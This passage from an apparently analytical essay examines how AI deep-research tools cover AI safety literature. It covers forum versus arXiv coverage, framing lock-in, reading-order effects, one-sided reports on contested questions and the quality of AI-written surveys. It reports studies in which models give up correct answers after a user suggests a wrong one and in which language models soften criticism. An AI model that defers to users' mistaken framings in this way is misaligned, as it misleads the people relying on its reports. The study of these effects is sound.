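|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Web of Science and Scopus | Alignment Forum and arXiv |
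| Period covered | Up to November 2023 | Up to 2022 |
| Clusters | Human and social concerns; safe reinforcement learning; supervised learning; adversarial attacks | Agent alignment; alignment foundations; tool alignment; AI governance; value alignment |
| Most common subject | Noise and outliers | Alignment foundations, the attempt to clarify the field's basic concepts |

The maps overlap in places. For example, safe reinforcement learning and agent alignment both deal with systems that learn by acting. But the neuroscientist's first impression from the first map would be that AI safety is an extension of ordinary reliability engineering, while the second map would make it look like a young theoretical subject with an applied branch.

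Leaving out forums probably explains part of the difference, because Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. The search terms also matter, because "robust" brings in many papers about noisy data whose authors may not know of the Alignment Forum. The clusters also depend on the researchers' choices, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing five clusters was partly subjective.

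Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use their map to argue against treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They show convincingly that a large body of safety research deals with other problems. The review can't show how large that body is compared with work on existential risk, because much of the existential-risk work is on forums it leaves out, such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They list this omission as a limitation and say that a truly comprehensive analysis would include both forums.

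The share of the field outside arXiv is also hard to estimate. Kirchner and colleagues started with three times as many forum posts as arXiv papers, but their arXiv list was incomplete for recent years. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's AI category, which added 4,621 papers and brought the arXiv total to more than twice the number of forum posts. The classifier was only moderately accurate, so some of those papers may not belong, but the ratio clearly depends on what counts as part of the field.

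### arXiv's rule on surveys and position papers

Some academic writing has also been harder to get onto arXiv since October 2025. According to the notice *Attention Authors*, arXiv's computer science category now considers position papers (which argue for a view instead of reporting new results) and survey articles only after they have passed peer review and been accepted by a journal or conference.

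404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of survey articles a month, many of them easy to produce with language models. arXiv described most as "little more than annotated bibliographies". It presented the requirement for prior review as stricter enforcement, since it had never officially accepted such articles as a matter of course. The requirement doesn't apply to ordinary research papers.

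A tool that searches only arXiv therefore now misses new computer science surveys and position papers until they have passed peer review, and it never finds those that no journal or conference accepts. Older ones are still on arXiv. The delay matters most in young subfields. If specialists in AI control finished a good survey today, it might take months to reach arXiv, and by then some of the methods in it could be out of date.

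Authors can post such work elsewhere in the meantime. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invites Stanford authors to deposit their surveys and position papers and gives each one a permanent identifier. Papers spread across many sites are harder to find with a tool that relies on arXiv, but not necessarily with one that searches the web.

The rule also helps users of these tools by keeping many careless AI-written surveys off arXiv, a major source. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) examined reports on language-processing research from Google's and OpenAI's tools and found that they relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original works. If the surveys on arXiv were poor, their mistakes could easily pass into new reports. It isn't known whether the benefit of keeping out poor surveys outweighs the loss of good ones.

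### Collections that include forum work

The *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which grew out of Kirchner and colleagues' project, is the main attempt to put forum and academic work in one place. Its published version has 14,271 documents, including Alignment Forum posts, selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, relevant arXiv papers, newsletters, and material from YouTube channels. It also covers Distill and Transformer Circuits, so it could have filled the two gaps that readers noticed in the trader's database.

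The dataset also has weaknesses. Volunteers maintain it, and one of them said in the discussion of the trader's database that the published copy was out of date and the code needed work. It records the number of comments on each post but not their text, so it misses any criticism in them. According to its documentation, the LessWrong posts also overemphasize doom and existential risk, so someone who relied on the dataset alone would risk the opposite error from a reader of *AI Safety for Everyone*.

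Volunteers at AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, built a chatbot on this dataset. Like OpenScholar, it finds relevant passages and uses them to write an answer with links to the sources. It can adjust the difficulty of its answers, and it suggests follow-up questions that people have already answered. Its developers introduced it as a very early prototype that could make mistakes. It can explain a term such as "corrigibility" with forum sources, but it uses too few passages to review a subfield.

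A newer tool, Scry, lets an AI agent search forums and papers together. *Show LW*, its developer's announcement, describes a database covering LessWrong, arXiv and several other sites. An agent can filter it by exact conditions, such as a post's score, and by similarity of meaning. By September 2026, according to *Show EA* (2026), it held 500 terabytes of text and other data, and people could connect it to many ordinary AI chat programs. The neuroscientist could ask her agent for forum posts close in meaning to a particular arXiv paper, which a citation search can't do. Neither announcement measures how much of AI safety Scry covers.

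Authors can also get their work into the index by posting it on arXiv. Search tools can then find it, and citations to it start to count. One paper on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, began as a forum post and collected 57 citations within a few years of appearing on arXiv.

A forum post that already looks like a paper can be put on arXiv in less than an hour, according to supporters of the practice. Other posts take longer. One took perhaps 20 hours to write and well over 100 to turn into a paper. arXiv may also reject the result. It twice rejected a well-regarded forum analysis of grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. arXiv gave no explanation, and the second version was properly formatted.

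Most of this advice predates the 2025 rule, so it is less useful for posts that mainly make an argument, which are a large part of what the forums contribute. These may now count as position papers and need peer review before arXiv accepts them. Posts that report an experiment can still go to arXiv as research papers.

### How often do deep-research tools cite forums?

A tool that searches the open web can read forum posts without any of these remedies. LessWrong offers most of its pages in a plain-text version for AI agents, with a search function and the comments on each post. An agent can read a critique, sort the replies by score and follow a link to the author's response. In this respect, ChatGPT's and Claude's research tools have better access to AI safety work than many specialised academic assistants do.

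Even when deep-research tools can access a site, they may not use it. No published study seems to have counted how often they cite LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or laboratory websites in reports on AI safety. The available measurements cover other subjects and other sites.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the citations AI search engines gave in answers to general questions. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations. Of those citations, a third went to government websites and 8.8% (about 2% of the total) went to social media sites such as Reddit and YouTube. This suggests that the search engines favour official sources, but it is weak evidence about a technical subject on which governments have published much less.

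Such figures can also change quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations dropped within days in August 2026. If the same can happen to LessWrong, a count from one month may not hold for the next.

Research tools sometimes cite informal sources in academic work. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* found links to Facebook and Reddit in the surveys it examined, though it covered few reports and its authors recommend a larger study. A Facebook link is probably a flaw in a survey of language-processing research, but a link to the Alignment Forum might lead to the best source available for a review of AI control. A tool that learned to avoid all informal sites would therefore do worse in AI safety.

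The wording of the request also affects which sources a tool uses. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) tested the deep-research tools in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, running each three times with a request for primary research articles on a prompting technique and an instruction not to use reviews or non-research sources. ChatGPT and Claude followed the instruction, but Gemini still included sources such as blogs and tutorials. If the neuroscientist gives a similar instruction to make her report more reliable, she may exclude the forum posts without realising it.

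Counting forum citations would take many runs, because a forum post missing from one report could well appear in the next. In the same test, the three tools cited 157 different papers in total, but only three of them appeared in all nine reports. Even repeated runs of one tool had little in common. On average, two of ChatGPT's reference lists shared 31% of the works that appeared in either list, compared with 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini.

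### Should forum work count for less?

There is a good argument for giving forum posts less weight. Anyone can publish one, and readers can give it a high score because they like it, without checking it. Peer reviewers can ask for missing experiments or reject a paper whose conclusions go too far. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh limited their review mainly to peer-reviewed work to ensure a standard of quality and rigour.

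But this argument doesn't justify indexing all of arXiv and no forum posts, as many tools do. Papers on arXiv need not have passed peer review either, so this rule selects by format more than by quality. It can include an experiment published as a PDF but exclude the same experiment published as a web page. Some posts also get a form of public review in their comments. Readers found the missing papers in the trader's database this way, and a commenter spotted the invented titles in the *Shallow review*. But an obscure post with a serious error may get no comments.

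How much peer review matters also depends on the claim. If a post reports that a probe detects 95% of a model's lies, the neuroscientist can't easily tell whether the experiment was sound, so she has good reason to prefer a reviewed paper or an independent replication. But if another post argues that the probe's test set contains only obvious lies, she can check that in an afternoon by reading the test set. A literature review that excluded the second post because of where it appeared would leave out an objection she could check herself.

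## Do the tools reduce or amplify framing lock-in?

A tool that could search every paper and forum post would still have to choose what to read. That choice depends partly on how the user words the question and on what the tool finds first. In experiments, both changed what AI agents read or concluded, sometimes by a lot. The tools can also introduce a newcomer to another field's vocabulary or search from several angles, but there is less evidence that they do so without being asked. None of the experiments tested AI safety, so applying their results to it is an inference.

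### The split between safety and ethics

The split between AI safety and AI ethics is much wider than the one between competing framings within interpretability. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes safety research as mainly about controlling capable systems and preventing catastrophes, and ethics research as mainly about fairness, accountability and the harm AI already does. Some critics on the ethics side object that work on speculative risks takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Some on the engineering side object that recommendations about justice can be too vague to build into a model.

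Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these papers matched keywords from both fields. Among authors who wrote at least two of them, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group.

That figure probably overstates the split. A third group, for authors whose papers matched both kinds of keywords, included 51% of these authors. The overall figure is also higher than the one for safety (73.5%) or ethics (68.2%), so it presumably counts a collaboration between two mixed authors as staying within a group. The split looks more modest when compared with chance. Chains of at most five co-authorships linked 16.9% of possible pairs between safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the group labels at random. Co-authorship also doesn't show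 whose work these authors read.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines what the fields of AI safety and AI ethics study. Language models classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

| Share of papers whose abstract shows this | Safety | Ethics |
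|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Relies on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audits an AI system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety abstracts mostly described what a model does, such as producing harmful outputs, while ethics abstracts described who is affected. Only 8.8% of safety papers used any ethics vocabulary. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety's idea of catastrophe leaves out the harm that racism does to Black people. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms.

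Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this follows from their definitions. They defined safety narrowly, based on the definition AI developers use in their policies, and usually counted social bias in language models as ethics. To reduce this problem, they recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from its class. There is more reason for caution about the 11.3%, because catastrophic risk alone didn't count as harm to people. A paper on preventing human extinction could be counted as mentioning no harm to people.

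### One question in two vocabularies

Suppose the neuroscientist wants to build a probe that blocks harmful requests to a chatbot. Before she starts, she asks a deep-research tool what can go wrong with such filters. The table shows two ways to phrase her question, using terms from the keyword lists that Roytburg and Miller drew up for each field.

| | Safety vocabulary | Ethics vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
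| Question | How do guardrails and safety filters fail under jailbreaking and red teaming? | What disparate impact do content moderation and hate-speech filters have? |
| Likely sources | Machine learning and language-processing conferences, laboratory websites, the Alignment Forum | Ethics conferences such as FAccT, language-processing conferences, legal and social research |
| Main failure described | A harmful request gets through | The filter blocks harmless text from some groups more than others |
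| Likely next project | Make the probe harder to trick | Test the probe on different dialects |

Both questions are about the same kind of filter. Silva and Oduro found papers, presented as ethics research, showing that hate-speech classifiers, methods for removing toxic language and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. A search in safety vocabulary could easily miss these papers even if the tool's index included them all. A search in ethics vocabulary could just as easily miss the research on attacks, and the neuroscientist might then build a fair filter that is easy to get around.

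The likely sources in the table are predictions based on where each field publishes and which words it uses. A good tool might find the connection and search for both, depending partly on how strongly the user's wording steers it.

### The user's wording

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer. They used a program to create small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 very short documents, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Ten models searched these worlds in a limited number of steps, and each answered the same question with and without the wrong suggestion.

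In a separate test, the first page of search results always contained the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Xiao and Yu changed only whether the right or the wrong document came first. The table shows both effects in percentage points. It leaves out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, which gave too few usable responses.

| Model | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | Extra wrong answers when the wrong document came first |
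|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 66.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | 26.0 |

A wrong suggestion greatly reduced the accuracy of some models but had almost no effect on three of the Claude models. The two GPT models became much less likely to find documents that contradicted the suggestion. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax found such documents about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, either because they didn't open them or because they answered wrongly after reading them.

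If a suggestion can keep a model from finding a document in a collection of 29, a one-sided question could plausibly do the same in a search of thousands. The comparison is imperfect, because a framing isn't a wrong answer and real literature is far larger and messier than these worlds.

A newcomer may also not know the technical terms. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents on existing benchmark questions and on vaguer versions of them. Some versions replaced technical terms with generic words, such as "pain relievers" for "NSAIDs". Others left out the scope of the question or the user's preferences for the answer.

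The vaguer questions generally produced reports that met the original need less well. The agents searched more broadly and relied less on the user's words and more on what they had learned in training. Even when they recognised that information was missing, they often carried on without asking for it. However, in the tests that checked citations, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as they did with the clearer questions, so a report could pass every citation check and still answer the wrong question.

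If the neuroscientist asks about "tools for understanding AI" because she doesn't know the term "mechanistic interpretability", the model has to supply the framing. It will probably use the most common framing in its training data, though Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

Some tools ask the user questions before they search. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives Qwen's tool as an example and argues that this first exchange affects the whole report. The questions can clarify a vague request but can also narrow it. If a tool asked the neuroscientist whether she was more interested in circuits or sparse autoencoders, both choices would lead her towards reverse engineering.

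### What the tool reads first

Suppose a tool has found ten documents on whether sparse autoencoders are useful for safety. Five argue that they are, and each scores +1. The other five argue that they aren't, and each scores −1. The average of all ten is 0, but the tool reads only the first four:

- If the favourable documents come first, the tool reads four of them, and the average is +1.
- If the unfavourable documents come first, the average is −1.
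- If the two kinds alternate, the tool reads two of each, and the average is 0.

The ten documents are the same each time, and every citation in the report could be accurate. In a real search, a one-sided start could also affect the next queries.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this effect in Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent. They gave it 36 debatable claims and replaced its search tool with a fixed collection of documents for and against each claim. The search favoured supporting documents in half of the runs and opposing documents in the other half. They ran each claim three times under each condition, which made 216 runs, or 108 pairs, and both runs in a pair began with the same query.

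By the fourth search, the agent had written different queries in 63.9% of the pairs and selected a different sequence of documents in 75%. The order therefore affected both what the agent searched for and what it read.

Xiao and colleagues then averaged the scores of the first two documents in each run, using the same scale from −1 to +1. This average differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of the runs, it indicated a different overall position from that of the whole collection, for example in favour of a claim when the collection was neutral or against it. In a similar experiment on 200 medical questions, with up to four studies read per run, the difference between the two orders was 0.24.

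The researchers deliberately skewed the order of the search results, so these numbers show how much order can matter but not how one-sided ordinary results are. The researchers also measured only the documents the agent read, not the conclusions it wrote.

Xiao and Yu did measure final answers, and nearly all the models answered wrongly more often when the wrong document came first. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. This suggests that the problem arises mainly when a model has to choose what to open, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

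### Correcting for what a tool didn't read

Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction for one-sided reading. It gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the example with ten documents, suppose the agent picks one, and each favourable document has a 16% chance while each unfavourable one has a 4% chance. The expected score without correction is

5 × 0.16 × (+1) + 5 × 0.04 × (−1) = 0.6,

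which makes the evidence look favourable. The correction divides each score by ten times the document's chance of selection. A favourable document then counts as +0.625 and an unfavourable one as −2.5. Because the agent picks a favourable document 80% of the time, the expected score becomes

0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0,

the same as the average of all ten.

With this correction, a single unlikely document can change the result a great deal, so the full method also predicts what the unread documents say. In the test with 216 runs, the full method reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23 and the difference between the two orders from 0.58 to 0.07. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the predictions, which gave an error of 0.24 on their own.

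The method can't correct for documents that the agent had no chance of reading. If the five unfavourable documents were forum posts outside the index, the true average could be anywhere from 0 to +1, depending on the posts' content. Even calculating that range requires knowing how many documents are missing. Users of commercial tools don't know this number or the probability that the tool would select each document, so for now the method is more useful to people who build or audit the tools.

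### One-sided reports on debated questions

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested finished products, including the deep-research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, on 168 questions about contested issues. It counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the position in the question. The test is lenient because one opposing statement is enough to pass.

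The rate of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for ChatGPT's tool to 94.8% for Microsoft Copilot's, with Gemini's at 80.1%. Although ChatGPT's reports were long, averaging about 142 statements across all the questions in the study, more than half of its reports on contested issues presented only one side.

For example, when the researchers asked ChatGPT's tool why we should ban bottled water, the report mainly argued for a ban. When they asked why we should not, the report described bottled water as having the lowest environmental footprint of all packaged drinks and cited a university where a ban had led to 8.5% more plastic bottles in the waste, because students bought other drinks. Someone who read only one report would have seen a well-sourced case for whichever answer the question implied.

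The questions were leading, so the results partly measure how closely the tools follow instructions. A person who asks for reasons to ban something may want only those reasons. Without neutral versions of the questions, the study can't show how much of the one-sidedness came from the wording. Deep research was somewhat more balanced than ordinary web search in ChatGPT, which gave one-sided answers to 69.7% of the questions. But the data are from August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

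The neuroscientist could easily ask a leading question without meaning to, such as "Why is mechanistic interpretability important for AI safety?" Language models also tend to soften criticism, so any objections in the report might seem less serious than they are.

A report can also include both sides of a debate and still have only one framing. For example, it could give equal space to people who think researchers can fully reverse-engineer a network and people who think they can't. It would count as balanced in this test even if it never mentioned that a simple probe may be enough for some safety problems.

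### Recycled categories

Framings can also pass from one survey to the next. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) argue that people are posting too many AI-written surveys on arXiv. Many of the surveys they suspected were AI-written copied their categories from existing sources, sometimes even Wikipedia. For example, several surveys of Vision Transformers, a type of image-processing network, had similar sections on architectures and applications. A more original survey might have grouped the same papers by how they save computing power.

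Lin and colleagues also compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic. On average, two surveys shared about 60% to 70% of their references, possibly because language models had supplied the same well-known papers to different authors.

This overlap is weak evidence, because ten surveys on one topic can't represent a whole field. Lin and colleagues didn't know for certain which surveys AI had written, and they gave no comparable figure for surveys written without it. Human authors also cite the same standard papers, especially on a narrow topic. Lin and colleagues describe the overlap as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

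They also warn that AI-written surveys might begin to cite one another, which would make weak work and its categories more visible. This is a prediction, but SurveyForge already uses the outlines of earlier surveys as examples, and some deep-research reports rely heavily on surveys. If a few early surveys divide interpretability into circuits, features and probes, later tools could repeat that division until it looks like a consensus. arXiv's requirement that surveys first pass peer review should slow this down, at least for new computer science surveys.

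People recycle categories too. The *Shallow review*, for example, started from its list for the previous year. But a popular tool could spread the same categories to thousands of readers who think they have each done their own search.

### How the tools can widen a search

A newcomer without these tools would also start from someone's framing, perhaps that of a supervisor, a course or the first forum she found. A tool helps her if it is broader than that starting point. Some AI-written sources, such as the Longterm Wiki, also state their viewpoint, which makes their framing easy to see.

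The tools' most obvious advantage is that they can translate between the vocabularies of AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller point out that interpretability in safety and transparency in ethics both deal with systems that people can't see into. Scalable oversight in safety, which looks for ways to supervise very capable systems, also overlaps with accountability in ethics. Language models are trained on both literatures, so the neuroscientist could ask one how ethics researchers would describe her filter problem. The answer might include "content moderation" and "disparate impact", which would lead her to the research on dialects.

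In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, replacing technical terms with everyday words made a noticeable difference, which suggests that tools don't always translate well between vocabularies on their own. But the agents weren't told to look for other vocabularies, and the experiment didn't test replacing one field's terms with another's. A tool may do much better when a user asks it to translate.

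Some systems deliberately search from several perspectives. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes STORM as a research system that writes varied queries, collects sources and arranges them into an outline before writing a report. A later version, Co-STORM, adds a discussion among several agents and a mind map that changes as they work. For the question about filters, one set of queries might reflect a security researcher's concerns and another those of a person whose dialect the filter blocks.

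Using several perspectives should help if they really differ, but if one language model proposes them all, they may share its assumptions. STORM and Co-STORM also write the report from stored searches and findings, so an early bias could still affect the report.

*Explore Before Committing* (2026) introduces HypoSearch, which tries to prevent early commitment to one direction. At each stage, HypoSearch checks whether the question is open enough to need several directions. If so, it writes a hypothesis for each, searches for evidence on all of them in parallel and compares the results. In a search on interpretability, it could explore reverse engineering and practical tools separately before choosing which to pursue further. This directly addresses the problem of reading order, though it still depends on a model generating the right alternatives.

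In Xiao and Yu's study, telling models to look for opposing evidence sometimes led them to open more of it but give less accurate answers. In other cases, accuracy improved although they opened about as much of it as before. So a model that finds opposing evidence won't necessarily use it well.

The tools may also introduce a newcomer to work from outside her own circle, since language models cite fewer of a writer's close colleagues than human authors do. But researchers outside that circle could still share her framing.

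Variation between reports could also help. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* found in its test that reports covered different research fields, so a second report might introduce a field that the first one missed. But this variation isn't designed to balance the first report, and two reports with very different references can still divide the subject in the same way.

### AI use and the breadth of science

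Studies of whole fields could show whether AI narrows research in practice. The best-known result comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024), which Nature accepted for publication. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify papers that applied AI methods among 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025.

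Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure breadth, they computed an embedding for each paper and compared how widely samples of papers were spread. Papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than papers that didn't. Papers that cited the same AI-using paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same paper written without AI. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data, where many work in parallel without building on one another's results.

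This is only indirect evidence about literature tools. Most of the papers used older machine learning methods to analyse data. The study identified AI use from titles and abstracts, so it would count a chemist who trained a model to predict how molecules behave, but probably not one who asked ChatGPT for a literature review. It also left out computer science and couldn't establish that AI caused the narrowing. Its results since 2023 look similar but are preliminary.

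*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and to receive more citations, though this depended on how the authors used it. This could be true even if the papers as a group concentrate on fewer topics, since each paper might still combine ideas in a new way. This study also couldn't measure uses of AI that don't show up in publication records, which would include most literature searches.

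### From the report to the newcomer's next question

Researchers have measured how wording and reading order affect AI agents, and how often reports on contested issues are one-sided. But framing lock-in also requires the report to change what a person does next, and researchers still mostly infer that effect rather than measure it. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) likewise says that research has largely not explored how far people reinforce their own biases by using language models.

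Wen and colleagues collected a small amount of relevant evidence before their experiment. They recorded two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep-research tool, and found 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final question contained information missing from the first. About 37% of the 176 added technical terms, and 45% added limits on scope, such as a time period or a place.

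These changes could be signs of learning, lock-in or both. If the neuroscientist first asks about "understanding AI models" and later about "circuit discovery", she has learned a useful term but has also moved towards one framing. The counts don't show whether the new terms came from the tool's answers or whether the researchers stopped considering other approaches.

Two weeks is also too short to show which projects people choose. That would require following newcomers for months and comparing those who began with an AI-written review to those who began some other way. None of the studies above did this.

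## Do readers understand a field better with these reviews?

A newcomer may like a review, be able to answer questions from it, or later do better research because of it. None of these guarantees the others. The neuroscientist could find a report on interpretability clear and well organised but be unable to explain a week later what a sparse autoencoder does. She could also learn every term and still choose a project that specialists have given up on.

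A few small studies have measured whether people like AI-written literature reviews. Tests of whether the reviews answer questions have mostly used language models instead of people as the readers. No published study seems to have tracked readers' later research.

### Whether readers like them

Zhang and colleagues asked three AI researchers how useful SurveyWeave's surveys would be to a researcher "getting up to speed on this topic". Their 25 ratings averaged 4.28 out of 5, and none was below 3. However, the raters were co-authors of the paper, knew that SurveyWeave had written the surveys, and saw no other surveys for comparison. They also completed only 25 of their 45 assigned ratings.

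The published figures imply ten ratings of 5, twelve of 4 and three of 3. On the raters' scale, a 4 meant that a survey was accurate and well organised but mostly summarised papers "without much insight". So raters credited a survey with insight beyond summary in only ten of the 25 ratings. The most common criticisms included missing overviews, abrupt changes of topic and missing formal definitions. These faults probably matter more to a newcomer than to an expert, who can supply a missing definition from memory.

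In a stricter test, Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyAgent-HKA*, had five PhD students compare ten of the system's surveys with human-written ones on the same topics, without telling them which was which. The human-written surveys had a clear advantage. One student preferred the human version because it compared methods clearly, and another complained that the AI version only listed related work. The blinding wasn't perfect, as one student noted that a survey showed clear signs of AI generation.

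In a separate study, 30 students gave 83 responses on how useful the surveys were. Most ratings were 3 or 4 out of 5, though research insights rated somewhat lower than the overview of the field and the references. The students chose surveys on topics they already knew, which helped them judge the content, so the study can't show whether a beginner would have understood it.

Bao and colleagues also counted the remaining faults. Too little discussion of open problems (16 cases) and too little comparison between papers (14) were more common than citations that didn't support the claim (8). Some of this difference may arise because a reader can spot a missing comparison without opening any sources.

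These surveys came from much older models than SurveyWeave's, so the two sets of ratings don't show which system is better. The gap between AI-written and human-written surveys may also have narrowed since.

### Whether the reviews answer questions

*SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-written surveys answer the questions a reader might have. The test covered 20 computer science topics, including the alignment, safety and explainability of language models. A language model stood in for the reader and had to answer each question using only passages from the survey. A language model then scored each answer, giving it zero if the passages didn't support it.

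On general questions, such as how to define the topic or how it had developed, OpenAI's deep-research tool won more than half of the comparisons in six of seven categories, apparently against human-written surveys. It did best on history, winning 78% of them.

Other questions were about details, such as how several methods for the same task differ. The last column of the table shows the scores on these questions. The other two columns show an AI judge's ratings of the content of the same surveys, with and without a human-written survey for comparison.

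| Survey writer | Content, no human survey shown (out of 5) | Content, human survey shown (out of 5) | Detailed questions (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM×MapReduce-V2, a survey generator | 5.00 | 4.20 | 3.19 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4.97 | 4.42 | 1.97 |
| AutoSurvey | 5.00 | 4.03 | 1.58 |
| SurveyForge | 5.00 | 4.03 | 1.48 |
| Human authors | 4.94 | 5 (fixed) | 10 (fixed) |

The AI-written surveys scored very poorly on detailed questions, but the test favoured the human-written surveys because Sun and colleagues based these questions on passages from them. An AI-written survey that covered other, equally useful details would have scored badly. Still, the results suggest that the tools are better at overviews than at details. A report might tell the neuroscientist what sparse autoencoders are and where they came from, but not how two ways of training them differ.

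The first column shows a problem with AI judges. Without a human survey for comparison, the judge gave every system almost full marks and rated the human surveys slightly lower. The second column can't correct this, because the human score was fixed at 5 in advance.

The AI-written surveys also scored lower on newer topics. OpenAI's tool averaged 4.60 for content on the ten older topics and 4.24 on the ten newer ones. A newcomer to a young subfield such as AI control might therefore get a weaker review than a newcomer to an established one.

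A language model can also answer a question from a passage on page 40 even if the survey never prepared a human reader to understand that passage, so the quiz would miss many of the faults that SurveyWeave's raters described. SurveyWeave's coverage test has a similar weakness. Each item on its checklists names an idea that "a newcomer must understand", but language models wrote the items and graded the surveys.

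### How far AI judges agree with human reviewers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with peer reviewers in *SurveyReview*, a separate project from SurveyWeave. They collected 1,630 peer reviews of 675 survey papers from several fields. Annotators turned each review into scores of −2, −1, +1 or +2 for the paper's readability, structure, comprehensiveness and critical depth.

GPT-5.2's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 1.15 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.25 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.53. GPT-5.2 did worst on structure, with an average error of 1.47, and newcomers depend heavily on a clear structure. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on the reviews had an overall error of 0.69.

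That improvement is less impressive than it looks. About 66% of the human scores were −1, 4% were −2, 25% were +1 and 5% were +2. A judge that gave every survey −1 without reading it would have an average error of about

0.04 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 ≈ 0.7,

which is about the same as the trained model's. This calculation uses the whole dataset, and the surveys in the test may have had slightly different scores. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, the trained model would do slightly better than the constant judge. But it may have learned mainly how harsh reviewers are, and not how to tell a good survey from a bad one.

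Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic goal. Even the annotators, who only had to interpret the reviews, gave different scores in a quarter of the 280 cases that two of them checked. Newer judges may do better, but for now a high score from an AI judge is weak evidence that a survey would help a human reader.

### Learning from AI summaries or web search

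There are experiments with human learners, but they use short summaries on everyday topics. The best known are by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, who published seven experiments with 10,462 participants in *PNAS Nexus* in October 2025. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several of them:

- In the first, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote advice for a friend.
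- In the second, 1,979 people did the same task but could enter only one query. They all received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary.
- In the third, people learned about healthier living from either Google's ordinary results or its AI Overview, a summary above the results.

People who used the summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned less. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and varied less from person to person. In another experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

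Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that in all the experiments, people gained shallower knowledge from chatbot summaries than from web links. According to Hedrih, this difference remained when web links were added to the summaries. A literature review also comes with links, but they may not help a reader who doesn't open them.

Hedrih gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Experiments this large can detect effects too small to matter to a learner. The outcomes he describes also don't directly test knowledge, since a person could write short advice and still know the answers to factual questions.

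*Althea* (2026) comes closer to testing learning. Participants judged whether claims were true, then judged the same claims again at a follow-up. Those who had received AI summaries judged 85% of the claims correctly at first, but only 58% at the follow-up. A control group fell from 58% to 49%, so some of the summaries' benefit lasted.

People who had searched for evidence themselves did better than every other group on claims they hadn't seen before. This suggests that they learned how to check a claim, whereas the summaries mostly supplied answers. But only 46% of the people who searched returned for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who returned may have been unusually motivated.

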